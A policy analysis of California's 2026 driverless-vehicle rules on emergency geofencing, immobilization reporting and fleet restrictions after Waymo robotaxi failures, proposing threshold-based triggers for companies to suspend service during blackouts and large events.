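CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking* reports that companies must ensure their fleets exit the area within two minutes. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says that companies have two minutes to direct their fleets to leave. It says cars already inside must exit, but gives no deadline for them to do so.

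The law requires a company to "issue direction to its fleet to leave or avoid the area" within two minutes. After companies objected that the draft regulations went further, the department changed its definition to match the law. A company therefore meets the deadline by sending the order, even if its cars are still in the street. The law does not require each car to confirm that it received the order, which is a serious weakness when a crowd has overloaded the phone network.

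At 5 metres a second, a car can travel 600 metres in two minutes, far enough to leave a small fire scene, but in gridlock it can't move. A company therefore couldn't meet a duty to empty the area in two minutes when it would matter most. But if the company only has to send an order, a fire crew facing a stationary car won't know when it will move. It would help to also require a second message from the company after five minutes, listing the cars still inside and when a roadside crew will reach each one.

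Nobody seems to have reported an emergency geofencing message on 4 July 2026, and San Francisco may not have had a working system for sending one. Once an official asks to start using the system, a company has 30 business days to provide the necessary information. If the city asked on the day the law took effect, Waymo had until mid-August to provide it.

The law also defines an emergency as a "sudden, unexpected occurrence". A fireworks show that the city has planned for months is neither, though a blocked ambulance route during the show would probably qualify. The city can therefore order robotaxis away from a burning building, but it needs Waymo's consent to keep them away from the show.

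### Partial restrictions and reports

The California DMV can now cut the number of a fleet's cars in an area, limit the hours, roads or weather in which they run, or require a human on board. It normally gives 30 days' notice, but can act at once against an "imminent hazard", which it defines as a substantial likelihood of causing or worsening a severe injury. A traffic jam might meet that definition if it trapped ambulances, but not if it only delayed people. The DMV may also immediately suspend cars whose driving software is under an open federal recall. Waymo's flood recall in April covered its entire driverless fleet, so this power could have taken every Waymo in California off the road.

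To use these powers well, the department needs to know what went wrong. Companies must now report each time a vehicle is immobilized, including when and where it happened, how long it lasted, how the car was moved, and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. They must also state whether several of their cars were immobilized at the same time and blocking a lane within 50 metres of one another.

That last item should reveal some correlated failures. About seven cars fit nose to tail in 50 metres, so a row like the one on Edie Road would count if the cars needed retrieval. Fifty cars stranded on fifty different blocks would each appear as a separate case, although the department could spot the pattern from the times and coordinates. The reports omit cars that eventually drive away by themselves, which would have excluded more than 96% of the stoppage events in the blackout.

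Sources give different start dates for some of the rules. The California Assembly Transportation Committee writes that police could issue notices of noncompliance, the nearest equivalent to a traffic ticket for a robotaxi, from 1 January 2026, but the regulation gives 1 July. The later date must be right, because according to Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 38752*, the law on these notices could not take effect until the department had issued its rules. The notices carry no set penalty.

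Companies report monthly on test cars, starting 120 days after the rules took effect, which would be late August if the rules took effect on approval. Commercial services report quarterly, starting with the first full quarter, July to September. Waymo's first report should therefore include any car that someone had to retrieve from a live traffic lane on the Fourth of July. Companies can redact what they consider confidential if they justify it, so the public may learn less than the department does.

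### Proposals since the failures

In his July letter, Mayor Lurie argued that California's rules do not adequately cover major incidents, "planned or not". According to ABC7 San Francisco, he asked for overrides that work, more openness before, during and after big events, and proof that robotaxis can handle large-scale incidents. The request for proof would change the most, because companies would have to show in advance that their fleets could cope. The state does not seem to have adopted such a requirement, and would first need to decide what counts as proof, such as passing a simulation of a fireworks night.

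Representative Mullin announced his federal proposal at a San Francisco fire station on 28 July, with Lurie beside him. Pho (2026), in *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*, reports that the standards are meant to stop robotaxis from blocking emergency crews, driving through crime scenes and backing up traffic at junctions. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. A separate House bill, the SELF DRIVE Act, would be the first federal law on autonomous vehicle safety. It was still a draft in May, and Congress did not pass earlier versions in 2017 and 2021.

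The utilities commission opened its rulemaking in August 2025 and has not finished it. Among other things, it asked whether a company that changes its operational design domain in a way that affects passenger safety should file a new 30-day attestation. Waymo opposed this, arguing that companies already in service have the road experience the attestation was meant to ensure. That experience may not help much in a new city with different floods and festivals. The commission's September proposal does not address emergency plans, which the commission may or may not take up later.

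China acted much faster after Wuhan. Its pause on new permits stopped companies from adding cars, starting new tests or expanding to more cities, Gioino writes, citing Bloomberg. The pause limited how large the next failure could be, but existing fleets in other cities could keep running. Nobody has published the cause of the Wuhan failure, so it is hard to know what a company would have to prove before the pause could end. It is also unclear whether the pause has ended.

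### A gate for the evening itself

No California rule specifies when a company must suspend its own service. During the blackout, Waymo kept offering rides for almost an hour after help requests surged. Waymo says incident managers are on duty at all hours, but it has not published a threshold at which they must act.

With a live gate, the company would set that level in advance. It could watch how many cars have stopped, how busy its agents are and how long requests wait. Waiting times give a late warning, because a large pool of agents can keep up until nearly all of them are busy. Requests can also undercount stopped cars, because a car that has lost its connection cannot send one. In a failure like Wuhan's, agents might see few requests while a hundred cars stood in the road. The gate should therefore count a car that loses contact as stopped until contact is restored.

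Suppose a district normally has two stoppage events every ten minutes, at random moments. If μ is the normal average, the chance of at least *k* stops in one ten-minute period is

$$1-\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\frac{e^{-\mu}\mu^i}{i!}.$$

A year has 52,560 such periods. A threshold of eight stops would give about 58 false alarms a year, or roughly one a week. A threshold of ten would give two or three a year, and twelve would give one in about 14 years. The company can therefore take a mild step at a low threshold and save drastic ones for higher thresholds.

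| Stops in ten minutes | Or agents' workload | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 70% of agents busy | Sends no more cars into the district |
| 12 | 90% of agents busy | Takes no bookings there and moves cars out in groups |
| 25 | Requests waiting more than 2 minutes | Suspends service across the city and gives dispatchers the location of every stopped car |

These levels are hypothetical. Real stops are not random, and one delivery van can hold up four Waymos, so false alarms would be more common than the formula predicts. The company should set the levels from its own records of ordinary evenings. Frequent mild alarms would still delay few rides. If the district has 600 rides an hour and a weekly alarm delays all the rides due in the next 20 minutes, about 0.2% of rides are affected.

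During the blackout, Waymo logged an average of 24 stops every ten minutes across the affected area. The count must therefore have reached 25 at some point, but only Waymo knows how early.

The threshold for restarting a fleet should be lower than the one for stopping it, perhaps an hour with fewer than four stops in every ten minutes. With a single threshold, the company could suspend service at 7 pm, resume it at 7.10 and suspend it again at 7.20.

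### Stopping without stranding the cars

Recalling a fleet creates work for the agents who advise its cars. Suppose 300 cars leave a blacked-out district, each needs an agent's advice at two junctions, and each answer takes two minutes. If all the cars leave within 15 minutes, they need 80 agents, more than Waymo has on duty worldwide. Spreading the departures over an hour reduces the number to 20.

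Many of the cars do not need to return to the depot. An empty car can park on a quiet street if the space is legal and will stay out of the way. Agents should attend first to cars carrying passengers, then to those low on charge. The city could set aside a few car parks in advance so that a hundred cars are not all looking for kerb space. Cars already surrounded by people should usually stay where they are until the crowd thins.

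Each car also needs standing instructions for a lost connection, because an order to leave may never reach it. Before a fireworks show, the company could load a safe exit route and a list of parking places, and program the car to use them if it loses contact for several minutes.

The company is best placed to operate this gate because it sees the data first. But, as with floods, it bears only part of the harm from a stranded fleet, so it has reason to set the levels too high. The state could approve the levels as part of the permit and later check the logs to see whether the company obeyed them.

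### Secrecy, local power and the cost of stopping

Companies will object to sharing the data. When Waymo disclosed its blackout stops, it called the disclosure voluntary and reserved the right to keep such figures confidential elsewhere. Companies have the strongest case for keeping their fleets' ordinary movements secret, since a competitor could learn something from a detailed map of where Waymo's cars wait and when. But dispatchers hardly need that information. A live count of stopped cars per district, sent only to dispatchers, would reveal far less and still help them route an ambulance.

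Companies can also fairly complain about following different rules in every town. In *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*, NHTSA promises a single national standard to replace the "patchwork" of existing rules, and a three-year, $5 million project to help develop performance standards. The same announcement allows Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 robotaxis a year for two years, so fleets may grow well before the standards are ready. National rules suit the parts that should work the same everywhere, such as how a car receives a geofence, but a federal agency will not know which street a volunteer has just closed.

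For emergency geofencing, the state already sets the duty and local officials choose the area. This is a sensible division that could also work for planned events. A city hostile to robotaxis might abuse this power by declaring an event every weekend, so the state would need to limit the size and duration of closures and let companies appeal.

Taking the cars off the road also adds risk if they crash less often than human drivers do. Suppose human drivers have one serious crash every 4 million miles and robotaxis have 90% fewer, in line with Waymo's own comparison. Suspending 1,000 cars for six hours, when each would have averaged ten miles an hour, removes 60,000 miles of driving. If people drive all those miles instead, they will have about one extra serious crash for every 74 such suspensions. If the human crash rate triples on a holiday night, perhaps because more people drink, and the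 robotaxi rate stays the same, there will be about one extra serious crash for every 23.

An occasional suspension would therefore reduce safety only slightly, and preventing one long ambulance delay could easily make up for that. A permanent ban would reduce safety much more. Waymo's comparison mostly covers driving on ordinary days, so the safety advantage may be smaller in a packed street. Crash statistics also leave out delays, such as a patient waiting 40 minutes because a robotaxi is in the way.

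The hardest objection to answer is that each gate tends to test for the last disaster. Waymo's fixes for dark signals did little to help on the Fourth of July. California asks permit applicants to identify conditions their cars cannot handle. Its examples include snow, fog, wet roads and construction zones, but not power cuts or festival crowds, and a longer list would still miss something. A live gate has less of this problem because it responds to stopped cars and busy agents, whatever the cause. But it acts only after the first cars are in trouble, and by then a crowd may have blocked their way out.
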